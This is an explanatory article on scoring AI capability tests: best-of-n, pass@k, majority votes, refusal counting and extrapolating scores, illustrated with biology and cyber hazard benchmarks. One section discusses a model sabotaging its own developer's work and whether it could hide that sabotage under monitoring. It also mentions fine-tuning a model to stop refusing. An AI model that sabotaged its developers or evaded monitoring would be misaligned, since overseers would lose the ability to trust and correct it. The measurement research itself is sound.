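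AI agents in 2024 gained less from extra time than people did. According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), the best AI systems scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high when both had 32 hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) explains that each expert was limited to eight hours, so the human score for 32 hours must also combine several attempts. The experts could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores.

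Newer models make better use of long runs. In *Infrathon*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave six models 24 hours per run to optimise AI infrastructure. In 135 of the 150 runs, the model was still improving its result in the second half. The models' ranking also changed with the length of the test. A two-hour limit would miss such late gains, and 16 short runs might not recover them.

However, many agents stop long before their time is up. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, analysed 665 runs by seven models on 36 research-engineering tasks with limits of two to 12 hours. In 66% of the runs, the agent stopped by itself, typically after about a third of its time. Zheng and colleagues then recombined the recorded runs to estimate the scores under different rules for stopping and restarting. Starting a fresh run whenever the agent quit, and keeping the best result,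 raised the score by 4.4 points out of 100. But stopping an agent that was still working after a tenth of its time, and giving the remaining time to a fresh run, lowered the score by 5.8 points.

The best way to divide the time therefore depends on the model. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro typically used only 21% of their time, and restarting them added 13.4 and 7.3 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically used 95%, which left little time for restarts. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2 with different time limits. Single runs kept improving as the limit rose, but with a total budget of six hours, the best-of-n score levelled off once each run had about three hours. Testers who want to know the most a model can do should try more than one way of dividing the time.

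### Google DeepMind's 24 runs

Google DeepMind uses RE-Bench to judge how close its models are to automating AI research. For Gemini 3 Pro, it left out two of the seven tasks because they require internet access. It scored four of the other five as follows:

1. The model makes 24 separate runs at the task, each limited to two hours.
2. The testers draw 16 of the 24 scores at random and note the highest. Sixteen runs of two hours add up to the 32-hour budget.
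3. They repeat the draw many times and collect the highest scores.
4. They take a 95% range from the percentiles of those highest scores.

This procedure needs 48 hours of running time per task. Making 24 runs of 32 hours each would take 768.

The range can understate what the model can do, because its upper end cannot exceed the best score in the testers' 24 runs. If Google DeepMind drew the scores with replacement, as is usual in a bootstrap, the best run appeared in about 49% of the draws, and the 95% range stretched from the fifth-best run to the best one. Suppose a model produces an outstanding result in 5% of its runs. Someone who made 16 new runs would have a 56% chance of getting at least one such result. But there is a 29% chance that none of the testers' 24 runs would be outstanding, and then the whole range would lie below the outstanding results the model can produce.

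Drawing with replacement also makes the average slightly too low. The exact counterpart of the pass@k estimator would average over all groups of 16 different runs, and two-thirds of those groups contain the best run.

Gemini 3 Pro had an average score of 1.04, on a scale where a human-written solution scores 1. In February 2026 Google DeepMind reported an average of 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in its Deep Think mode. That model cut the running time of the fine-tuning script from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution cut it to 94. Part of the improvement may come from the extra computing power that Deep Think uses during the 32 hours.

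Both averages were below the company's alert threshold, although they were above the human reference. RE-Bench covers only a small part of what AI researchers do, so a low score is stronger evidence that a model can't automate research than a high score is that it can. In October 2026, Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon included a broader assessment of AI research, which found no significant acceleration of the whole research process, even though models were automating some parts of it.

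### How much the best run adds

The gain from keeping the best run depends on the number of runs and on how much their scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected best score is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and that multiple depends only on the number of runs.

Suppose model A has a mean score of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10, while model B has a mean of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.30.

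| Runs (n) | Standard deviations above the mean | Expected best score, model A | Expected best score, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 1.13 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.93 | 1.30 |

Model A is better on a typical run, but model B overtakes it with two runs and is far ahead with 16. Each fourfold increase in runs adds less than the one before. For model B, going from one run to four adds 0.31, and going from 16 to 64 adds 0.17.

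Real scores rarely follow a bell curve exactly. If most runs fail completely and a few do very well, the best score may stay low for the first few runs and then jump. There may also be a limit to how good a solution can be, and the best score stops rising once it reaches that limit. Even so, a best-of-16 score is hard to interpret without the mean, because a score of 1.13 could come from a model that is consistently that good or from an erratic one like model B.

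### When nobody can see the score

Google DeepMind scored the fifth task, the Scaling Law Experiment, differently. The agent uses small training runs to predict which settings would work best in a much larger one. It can't see its score, so it can't choose its best result, and the company therefore used the mean of all the agent's runs. An agent that had to submit one of 16 predictions without knowing which was best would get the mean score on average, and making more predictions wouldn't raise that average.

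The overall average of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro thus seems to combine four best-of-16 scores with one mean. Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on both the Scaling Law Experiment and Optimize LLM Foundry. Its average run improved that much on the Scaling Law Experiment, but on Optimize LLM Foundry the gain was in its best runs, and its average run may have improved by more or less.

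The same condition applies to every score that credits the best of several attempts, because extra attempts help only someone who can tell a success from a failure. Zheng and colleagues tested what happens without that ability by restarting agents that had quit and keeping the last run's final result instead of the best result. Scores were 7.7 points lower than with a single run on one benchmark and 8.6 points lower on another, because restarting could replace a good result with a worse one.

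People can often judge results roughly and so get part of the benefit. In the bell-curve example, model B gains 0.53 from 16 runs if the user can see the true scores. If the user's ratings also follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5 with the true scores, choosing the highest-rated run brings half of that gain, for an expected score of about 0.86. A correlation of zero brings no gain. When Chen and colleagues picked one of 100 Codex programs by the model's confidence, they got only about a sixth of the improvement that the unit tests made possible.

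Tests of dangerous capabilities differ greatly in how easy it is to recognise a success:

| Task | What the user can see after an attempt | Can the user pick out the best attempt? |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | Whether the model recovered the hidden string | Yes |
| Crashing a program | Whether the program crashed | Yes |
| Speeding up a training script | The running time and the trained model | Yes, after checking that the script still works |
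| Scaling Law Experiment | A prediction with no score | No |
| Writing a laboratory protocol | A plausible set of instructions | Not reliably without expert knowledge or an experiment |

A capture-the-flag task is close to the ideal case for taking the best run. In one type OpenAI used, the model has to break into a machine with vulnerable software to read a string stored on it. Someone who has the string knows that the attack worked and can ignore the earlier failures.

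A laboratory protocol can look correct and still fail, and OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench shows that even specialists struggle to find the errors. Scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 protocols they had used themselves. For each protocol, they wrote three questions that each introduced a subtle or realistic mistake, such as poor mixing technique, and described the failed result. OpenAI then gave the questions to 12 other experts with PhDs. The 80th-percentile score was 36.4%, so most of the experts missed most of the mistakes.

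A novice who asked a model for ten protocols would probably find it even harder to choose between them without experimental results to compare. The best-of-10 score would overstate what the novice gets from the model, and the mean score would be closer. An expert might reject some of the bad protocols and do better than the mean. Anyone with a laboratory could also test the protocols one by one, but each failure would use up time and materials.

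Reports that give best-of-n scores for biology tasks should therefore state who is assumed to choose the best run. If testers use an answer key or an expert grader to find the best protocol, they assume that a novice could also identify it, which a real novice may be unable to do. The score can still be useful as an upper limit, but it is not a good estimate of how much the model would help a novice.

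### Apollo's two sabotage scores

OpenAI reported a mean of 0.56 and a best-of-10 score of 0.74 on Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.4's ability to sabotage work. If the scores on each task roughly follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs should be about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the gap of 0.18 suggests a standard deviation of about 0.12. The model's runs varied far less than those of model B in the example. On several hard tasks, GPT-5.4 did better than the human baselines.

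The relevance of GPT-5.4's two scores depends on who could choose between the attempts. A person who wanted to damage a competitor's software could have the model prepare ten versions in private, test them and use the most destructive one, so 0.74 is the better guide in that case. A model that tried to sabotage its own developer's work might have no private place to practise, and any of its weaker attempts could give it away. The mean is closer to what such a model could achieve with one attempt, but it is probably still too high if the developer is watching. The test used a simple simulated setting and did not directly measure whether GPT-5.4 could hide the sabotage or succeed under realistic monitoring.

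## Repeated answers on multiple-choice tests

Many tests of hazardous knowledge are multiple-choice, and pass@k is a poor way to score them because a model can earn credit by guessing. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time. Ten random guesses will include at least one right answer 94% of the time, because the chance of ten misses is 0.75^10, or 6%. Capture-the-flag tasks don't have this problem, since the answer is a long random string that a model can't guess.

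OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test has 60 questions about hands-on biological knowledge, each with four options. With six attempts per question, a model that picked answers at random would have an expected pass@6 of 82%, above the 80% threshold. A model that always answered 70% of the questions correctly and repeated the same wrong answer on each of the others would score 70% with any number of attempts, so pass@6 would rank it below the random one.

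### Guessing floors and the move to multi-select

The guessing floor is the score that random answers would earn. Testers can lower it with a multi-select format, in which the model reads several statements and gets credit only if it marks all the true ones and no others. Each statement can be true or false, so a question with m statements has 2^m possible answers.

| Format | One random guess | At least one right in ten guesses |
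|---|---|---|
| One answer out of four | 25% | 94% |
| Multi-select, 4 statements | 6.3% | 48% |
| Multi-select, 7 statements | 0.8% | 7.5% |
| Multi-select, 10 statements | 0.1% | 1.0% |

OpenAI's main virology test has changed from single-answer to multi-select questions. The questions come from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, and are about fixing laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) used the single-answer version, on which o1 scored 59%. In 2025 OpenAI reported that all its tested models, even the old GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40% on that version. By March 2026 OpenAI was using the multi-select version, which has four to ten statements per question and an expert baseline of 22.1%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same format and gives an expert score of 21.1% on the questions that don't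 need images.

OpenAI's cards don't explain the switch, but the scores suggest two reasons. The old version no longer separated weak models from experts, and its human average was close to what guessing alone would score. If the old questions had four options each, people who knew 20% of the answers and guessed the rest would have scored 40%. On the multi-select version, guessing adds at most a few points, so a score of 22% reflects real knowledge.

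Multi-select questions do not make pass@k safe to use, because a model can still guess part of the answer. Suppose it reliably classifies eight of ten statements correctly and guesses the other two. It has a 25% chance of getting the whole set right in one attempt, and a 94% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts.

The format can also hide useful knowledge. A model that judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get full credit on 66% of questions with four statements but only 35% of those with ten.

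### Shuffling the options and averaging

Google DeepMind asks its biology and chemistry questions repeatedly with the options shuffled, then averages the results to get a pass@1 score. This is meant to control for randomness in the model's answers and for position bias, a tendency to favour an option because of its place in the list.

Repetition alone would not remove position bias. A model that knows nothing and always picks the first of four options scores 40% if the right answer comes first in 40% of the questions. Asking again with the options in the same order gives the same score. If the options are shuffled, the model's average falls to 25%, the score expected from random guessing.

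However, shuffling makes pass@k a worse measure. If the right answers are spread evenly over the four positions and the order is fixed, the same model has a pass@10 of 25%, because it repeats its mistakes. Shuffling the options before each attempt makes each answer a new random guess, which raises the model's pass@10 to 94%.

Google DeepMind asked some models the questions more times than others because of constraints in its test environment, but the unequal number of repeats doesn't bias an average score.

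### Majority vote on hazard tests

A majority vote also avoids rewarding lucky guesses, but its effect depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. The table shows how often the vote is right when a model has a 40% chance of answering a four-option question correctly. Ties are settled at random.

| Wrong answers | 1 answer | 10 answers | 32 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over three options (20% each) | 40% | 62% | 85% | 99% |
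| All on one option (60%) | 40% | 27% | 13% | 2% |

Pass@10 would be 99% in both cases, but the vote distinguishes a model that picks the right answer most often from one that picks a particular wrong answer most often.

OpenAI has based its consensus scores on different numbers of answers. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports 69% on the tacit-knowledge test with a consensus of ten answers. To test o1's AI research skill, OpenAI used a consensus of 32 on 97 multiple-choice questions based on its own interviews for research engineers. It also tested o1 on 18 coding problems from those interviews. It reported pass@128 for these because they came with unit tests, so a candidate could check every answer and submit only one that passed, which wasn't possible with the multiple-choice questions. In 2026 OpenAI again used a consensus of 32, on one of GPT-5.4's biology tests.

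More votes do not always help. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to bring out the full biological ability of gpt-oss before OpenAI released it for anyone to download. They trained the model to stop refusing and to search the web, then increased the number of votes on the tacit-knowledge test. The score did not improve, and they concluded that voting was not an effective way to elicit the model's ability on that test. Perhaps the model gave nearly the same answer every time, or gains on some questions were offset by losses on others.

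The 80% threshold on this test is the score OpenAI got by taking the most common expert answer to each question. The median expert scored 57%, and OpenAI put the 80th-percentile expert at 63%. A model that averages 63% therefore matches a strong individual expert but falls well short of the threshold. Comparing the model's most common answers with the experts' would be fairer, although a vote among people with different training may correct more errors than a vote among copies of one model.

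### Three ways to count a refusal

Models often refuse to answer questions about dangerous biology, so testers have to decide how to score refusals. They can count them as failures, leave them out or count them as successes. If c is the share of all answers that are correct and r is the share that are refusals, the three scores are c, c/(1−r) and c+r. The second score is never lower than the first or higher than the third.

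OpenAI publishes the first and third scores. SecureBio uses the second, which it calls refusal-corrected accuracy. The table applies all three rules to OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra. The second score is calculated from the other two, assuming that OpenAI originally marked every refusal as wrong.

| Test | Refusals count as failures | Refusals left out | Refusals count as successes | Threshold |
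|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |
| Virology (multi-select) | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |

The rule changes the outcome only on the tacit-knowledge test, where the refusals amount to 16 of the 60 questions. SecureBio's own figure for Astra on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) was 57.8%, about 2 points below the calculated score, possibly because SecureBio tested a pre-release version of the model.

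Counting refusals as successes is cautious, but it means a model's score rises when it refuses more. A model that refused every question would score 100%, regardless of what it knew. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributed most of the very large jumps in Astra's reported scores to safety training rather than greater ability.

Leaving refusals out avoids that problem, but the remaining questions may be unusually easy or harmless. SecureBio faced this issue when it tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. On a test about working with human pathogens, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and refused almost no questions. GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4 scored higher on the questions they answered, but GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the test and Opus 4 refused over 90%. SecureBio's charts fade the results of models with many refusals and add a warning sign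 for those above 90%.

Suppose two models both score 65% on the questions they answer, but one refuses 35% of the test and the other refuses 90%. The first model's score on the whole test could be anywhere from 42% to 77%, depending on how many of the refused questions it would get right. The second model's could be from 6.5% to 96.5%, so its 65% is hardly evidence of how it would score on the whole test.

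Repeated attempts can narrow this range if a model refuses a question only some of the time. Suppose it refuses in six of ten attempts and answers correctly in the other four. The four correct answers are good evidence that it has the knowledge being tested, but if refusals count as failures, its score on the question is 40%. In a majority vote, testers should remove the refusals first, or the result will be a refusal, by six votes to four.

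Some refusals also contain the answer. In SecureBio's protein-design tasks, GPT-5.5 sometimes declined to help with the dangerous goal but then offered a harmless alternative that would have met the original request. When asked to choose a design tool, it refused to recommend one but named several correct ones as general examples. On one planning task, it stated a refusal in every run and still earned points. SecureBio's refusal-corrected score excludes such runs, so it can leave out help that a user would have received.

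Testers can avoid most of these difficulties by using a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained not to refuse. OpenAI used one for Astra's biology tests for the Critical level, but used the ordinary model with the adjusted scores for the tests in the table. When a helpful-only version isn't available, publishing c and r lets readers calculate all three scores.

### From a right answer to knowledge someone can use

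Repeated answers are good evidence of consistency. If a model picks the right answer from four options in all ten shuffled attempts, it is almost certainly not guessing, since the odds of that happening by chance are about one in a million. SecureBio used repeated answers when it tested OpenAI's ChatGPT agent in 2025. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card, SecureBio classed a question as hard if the earlier model o3 had answered it correctly in at most three of ten runs. ChatGPT agent performed much like o3 on the virology questions. It answered the ones that o3 always got right and failed the 15 hard ones.

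SecureBio's more recent results suggest that models answer such questions quite consistently. SecureBio averages at least ten runs of each knowledge test, and GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% ± 0.3% on the VCT's 322 questions. If the model had a 52% chance of answering each question correctly, ten runs would give a standard error of 0.9 points. The much smaller range suggests that it got most questions right either nearly always or almost never, unless SecureBio made far more than ten runs. If 0.3 is the standard error from ten runs, a second attempt at each question would have raised the share answered correctly at least once by only about 3 points. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* puts the next model's score at about 54%. The small range makes the difference between the two models easier to trust, at least on these questions.

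A model that consistently picks the right option on a multiple-choice test may still be unable to help a user with a failed experiment, because the test only requires it to recognise the right answer in a list, and the user has no such list. For this reason, OpenAI rewrote the ProtocolQA questions to require short written answers, and called the new version harder and more realistic. The written-answer version is the only test in the table on which Astra stayed below the threshold under every rule.

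A user also has to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology questions and computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

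That result is evidence against using pass@k to estimate what a novice gets from a model. Novices who could reliably pick the best of many answers should have done better than the models' single answers, but they often did worse. The evidence is limited, since only ten people worked on the multiple-choice and written questions, and they may not have asked the same question repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to poor use of the models, so more skilled users might close it. They also caution that a test with a single question and answer could underestimate or overestimate what a person can achieve over hours of conversation.

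Wrong answers can do more harm to a user's plans than missing ones. OpenAI reported that experts who tried a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent thought its incorrect details could set people with some experience back by months and cost them thousands of dollars. Pass@k leaves out those errors as long as one attempt is right. An average includes them but can't show which ones would matter in a laboratory, since only trials with real novices can measure that effect.

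Google DeepMind describes the knowledge in its multiple-choice questions as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. On that view, a low score is more informative than a high one, because it suggests that the model lacks something an attacker would need. But even a model that guesses every time is unlikely to score low on a single-answer test scored by pass@10.

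## Converting a score from one convention to another

If one developer reports pass@1 and another reports pass@12, a reader cannot convert one score into the other exactly from the average alone, because the result depends on how the successes are spread over the tasks.

Suppose two models both have a pass@1 of 50%. Model A always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others. Model B has a 50% chance of solving any task on each independent attempt. With ten attempts per task, model A still scores 50%, since retries don't help with tasks it can't do, while model B scores 1 − (1/2)^10, or 99.9%. Model B is therefore far better for someone who needs only one success. But it would rarely succeed ten times in a row, so its pass^10 score is 0.1%, compared with 50% for model A.

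If the testers publish the single-attempt success rate p for each task, readers can calculate pass@k by averaging 1 − (1−p)^k across the tasks. If they publish only the average, readers can still work out the highest and lowest values another score could have.

### What an average rules out

Pass@k is never below pass@1, because a model's chance of solving a task at least once in k attempts can't be lower than its chance of solving it on the first attempt. The two are equal only if the model either always or never solves each task, as model A does.

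The upper limit comes from diminishing returns. Extra attempts help more on a hard task than on one the model nearly always solves. Two tasks with success rates of 20% and 80% have pass@2 scores of 36% and 96%, for an average of 66%. Two tasks with success rates of 50% have the same pass@1, but their pass@2 is 75%. Evening out the success rates always raises pass@k in this way, so it is highest when all the tasks are equally hard for the model:

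pass@1 ≤ pass@k ≤ 1 − (1 − pass@1)^k

Rearranging the formula for tasks of equal difficulty gives the lowest pass@1 consistent with a reported pass@k, which is 1 − (1 − pass@k)^(1/k). The highest possible pass@1 is pass@k itself.

| Reported pass@12 | Lowest possible pass@1 | Highest possible pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 50% |
| 80% | 13% | 80% |
| 88% | 16% | 88% |
| 99% | 32% | 99% |

The third row is GPT-5.4's score on OpenAI's professional capture-the-flag tasks. If it was a true pass@12, the model's average success rate could have been as low as 16% or as high as 88%.

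Pass^k lies between (pass@1)^k, which it equals when all tasks are equally hard, and pass@1. For a task with probability p of being solved on each attempt, pass@2 is 2p − p² and pass^2 is p², so the two scores always add up to twice pass@1. A reader who has any two of these three scores can calculate the third.

Conversions between similar numbers of attempts are much more reliable. For m greater than k, pass@m is at least pass@k and at most 1 − (1 − pass@k)^(m/k). For example, if pass@10 is 50%, then pass@12 is between 50% and 56%, while pass@30 could be anything from 50% to 87.5%.

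### Testing the equal-difficulty formula

The equal-difficulty formula needs only one number, but it has given estimates that were much too high on real hacking tests.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on Google DeepMind's 50 hacking challenges. The model succeeded in 209 of 1,270 attempts, or 16%. With about 25 attempts per challenge, it should have solved 99% of the challenges at least once if they had all been equally hard. It solved 12, or possibly 11, the number that a later version of the paper gives and that fits the paper's list of successes.

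The list gives success rates for nine challenges, from 5% to 66%. It leaves out the two simplest, which only check that a model can follow basic instructions. If the model always solved those two and never solved any other unlisted challenge, its average success rate per challenge was 9.6%. The 16% is higher because it pools all the attempts, and the testers probably made more attempts at some of the easier challenges. Since pass@1 is an average over tasks, 9.6% is the fairer starting point.

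| Attempts per challenge | Score calculated from each challenge's success rate | Equal-difficulty formula, starting from 9.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 16% | 40% |
| 10 | 19% | 63% |
| 25 | 21% | 92% |

Even with the lower starting point, the formula predicts more than four times as many solved challenges as the success rates do. The model failed every attempt at nearly 40 of the challenges, so most of the extra attempts made no difference.

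The second test is SRE-Bench, in which a model has to work out what a program does without its source code. OpenAI's announcement post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores for one attempt and for four. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in a single attempt, so the equal-difficulty formula predicts 96% within four, but the reported figure was 68.7%. Astra scored 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four.

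The wording in the Astra system card suggests that these four-attempt scores may not be pass@4. OpenAI wrote that for pass@4 it reported "the maximum accuracy achieved by any of the trials". Read literally, this could mean that OpenAI ran the whole test four times and kept the best total. Such a best-of-4 score for the whole test would usually be only slightly higher than the average of the four runs.

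*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the benchmark, defines pass@4 as the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of four attempts. It also reports how many times Astra solved each of the 262 tasks. Astra solved 191 tasks four times, 33 three times, 23 twice and 13 once, and never solved the other two. It therefore solved 260 tasks at least once, which gives a pass@4 score of 99.2%. The best of four complete runs would have scored only about 90%.

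These five counts are enough to calculate every pass@k and pass^k score for up to four attempts:

| k | pass@k | Equal-difficulty formula | pass^k | Equal-difficulty formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 2 | 95% | 99% | 81% | 77% |
| 3 | 98% | over 99% | 76% | 68% |
| 4 | 99% | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |

The formula overstates how much Astra gains from retries and understates its reliability. For four attempts, it predicts almost no unsolved tasks, but there were two. The errors in pass@k look small because Astra's scores are close to 100%.

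For Sol, the breakdown by type of program explains why the formula fails so badly:

| Type of program | Tasks | pass@1 | pass@4 | Formula applied to this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network protocols | 64 | 94% | 100% | over 99.9% |
| File formats | 64 | 94% | 100% | over 99.9% |
| Games | 64 | 12.5% | 25% | 41% |
| Malware | 64 | 20% | 48% | 60% |
| Firmware | 6 | 83% | 83% | 99.9% |

Sol was close to model A from the first example, solving about half of the tasks almost every time and most of the others rarely or never. Applying the formula to each type of task separately and combining the results gives 76%, much closer to the actual 68.7% than the original estimate of 96%. Developers who don't want to publish results for every task could therefore make conversion easier by publishing averages for groups of similar tasks. The estimate will usually still be too high, because tasks within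 a group also differ. For example, Sol's pass@1 on the games ranged from 25% for those written in C to 2% for those written in Rust.

### Estimating the score for more attempts

Testers who made four attempts per task may want to know what a user could achieve with 100 attempts. The standard estimator can't calculate pass@k for k above four from their data, so they have to fit an assumed distribution of success rates to their results.

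*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* uses a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. A small α means that many tasks have success rates close to zero, and a small β means that many have rates close to 100%. The average success rate is α/(α+β). If the success rates follow this distribution, the number of successes on each task follows a "beta-binomial" distribution. The testers choose the α and β that make their observed counts most likely, then calculate:

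pass@k = 1 − β/(α+β) × (β+1)/(α+β+1) × … × (β+k−1)/(α+β+k−1)

Each fraction is the chance that the next attempt fails if all the earlier ones have failed. The fractions get larger with each attempt, because a task that the model has failed five times is probably hard. The equal-difficulty formula is wrong because it uses the same chance of failure for every attempt.

A rough version of this method needs only two published scores. For Astra, the curve that matches its pass@1 of 88.0% and pass@2 of 95.3% predicts a pass@4 of 98.4%, which would leave four tasks unsolved. Astra actually left two unsolved, so the estimate was too low by less than one percentage point.

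From Sol's pass@1 alone, its pass@10 could be anywhere from 56% to over 99.9%. Adding its pass@4 of 68.7% narrows the range to between 69% and 84%. Its pass@10 would be 69% if Sol could never solve 31% of the tasks and solved each of the rest in 81% of attempts. It would be 84% if Sol always solved about half of the tasks and solved each of the others in 11% of attempts. A Beta distribution fitted to the two scores gives a pass@10 of 75%.

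Predictions for many more attempts are less reliable. The same curve gives Sol a pass@100 of about 85%, but the two scores are consistent with anything from 69% to almost 100%. The estimate depends almost entirely on the curve's assumed shape, because four attempts per task give very little information about tasks that the model solves once in a hundred tries.

### Power laws and their limits

When the number of attempts is large, the share of tasks that remain unsolved often shrinks as a power of k. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives this from the distribution of success rates. If the density of tasks with very low success rates is proportional to p^(α−1), then for large k:

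1 − pass@k ≈ constant × k^(−α)

The success rates don't have to follow a Beta distribution exactly, because only the hardest tasks matter once there are many attempts. In the curve fitted to Sol's scores, α is about 0.23, so each doubling of attempts would eventually remove about 15% of the remaining failures. If every task were as hard for Sol as the average one, each extra attempt would remove 56% of the remaining failures.

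Bradley Brown and colleagues reported power laws of this kind in 2024, when they gave models many attempts at each problem. The finding was puzzling because the chance of failing every attempt at a single problem shrinks exponentially, which is much faster. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, explains the difference. Easy problems are soon solved, so the remaining failures come increasingly from very hard problems, and the average improves more and more slowly. The paper's data show exponential improvement on individual tasks and a power law on average, both for language models on 128 mathematics problems and for attempts to get advanced AI systems to comply with 159 harmful requests.

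*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* gives several reasons why it works badly to plot the known pass@k scores on logarithmic scales, draw a straight line through them and extend it as a power law. The points all come from the same attempts, so they share the same errors, and some are noisier than others. The power law may appear only after far more attempts than the testers have made, and some sets of tasks may not follow one at all. In the paper's experiments, the extended line often reached success rates above 100%.

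The beta-binomial method was the most accurate across the models and datasets. The paper tested it on recorded results from programming, mathematics and jailbreaking, with 10,000 attempts at each problem. Each test used a small sample of the attempts to predict pass@k for k between 10 and 1,000, then compared the predictions with the full record. For some models, the beta-binomial method's mean squared error was less than a tenth of that of the alternatives, so its typical error was less than a third of theirs.

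The paper lists exact errors only for a simulation with 64 problems, using a total of 256 attempts to predict pass@1000:

| Method | Typical error, equal attempts per problem | Typical error, more attempts at hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |
| Earlier method that sorts success rates into bins | 17 points | 5 points |

These figures are square roots of the published mean squared errors, and they probably understate the method's error in practice. The simulation drew success rates uniformly from 0 to 100%, which is a Beta distribution, so the method's main assumption held exactly. The true pass@1000 was also about 99.9%, so always guessing 100% would have been roughly as accurate as the method.

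The last column shows the benefit of adapting the number of attempts at each problem to earlier results, rather than making the same number at every problem. For each new attempt, the testers pick the problem with the fewest successes so far and, if several are tied, the one with the fewest attempts. This concentrates attempts on hard problems, which matter most for predictions at large k, because pass@1000 is almost the same whether a model's success rate on an easy problem is 25% or 75%. Choosing the number of attempts this way would bias an ordinary pass@1 estimate, but the beta-binomial fit remains valid.

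Dangerous capability tests are difficult for all of these methods because the tests have few tasks, which give little information about the shape of the curve near zero. Some of the tasks may also be impossible for the model. In another simulation from the paper, the model solved half of the problems on 30% of attempts and could never solve the other half. Its true pass@k could not exceed 50%, but when every problem got the same number of attempts, the fitted curve predicted too high a score because it counted some impossible problems as hard but solvable. Making more attempts at those problems corrected the error.

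A prediction can also be too low, because the method assumes independent attempts and a real attacker may learn from each failure.

### When the ranking changes

The ranking of some pairs of models reverses as the number of attempts increases, and training can cause such a reversal between two versions of the same model.

The best-studied case is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a common way to train models in mathematics and programming. The model makes several attempts at each problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) describes how this can raise pass@1 while reducing the number of problems the model can solve when given many attempts. According to Zhou, Yue and colleagues had earlier found this pattern across several training algorithms, model families and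 types of task.

Zhou attributes the loss to problems that the model rarely solves. If it succeeds in 1% of attempts, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer, and those groups give training no success to reinforce. Training on easier problems also makes the model's behaviour generally less varied, so the rare correct approach may disappear before the model has produced it often enough for training to strengthen it.

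A simplified version of Zhou's theory assumes that training pushes each success rate to 100% if it starts above some threshold and to zero if it starts below. Suppose the threshold is 10%, and before training the model has a 30% success rate on half of the tasks and 2% on the other half:

| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16% | 46% | 58% | 93% |
| After training | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

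Training triples the score for a single attempt, but with seven or more attempts the untrained version scores higher. If the tasks were cyberattacks and the attacker could make 100 attempts at each, the untrained version would be more dangerous.

Real training is less extreme, and the reversal is not inevitable. Zhou notes that a training process that measured the expected reward exactly would raise every success rate that was already above zero, so the losses come from using small groups of attempts. Zhou also tried a modified process that kept the model close to its original behaviour on problems where it had failed all eight attempts. Across three training runs on competition mathematics, this produced higher scores than ordinary training for both single attempts and large numbers of attempts.

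Those experiments used a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and don't show how often this happens when developers train their strongest models. Testers can check for it by running the same tasks on snapshots from different stages of training. Anthropic did this for Sonnet 4.6 and found no significant difference.

The ranking of two models can also change with the number of attempts because the models have different strengths. On SRE-Bench, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 53.9% with one attempt and 61.8% with four. Astra, at its lowest reasoning-effort setting, scored 52.3% and 67.2%. Spence and colleagues report that Mythos 5.1 solved nearly all the network-protocol and file-format tasks on every attempt, but averaged only 5% on games and 8% on malware, so retries added little to its score. The comparison is imperfect because the models ran in different agent software and Mythos 5.1 used its highest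 effort setting. Its 1.6-point lead at pass@1 could also be due to chance.

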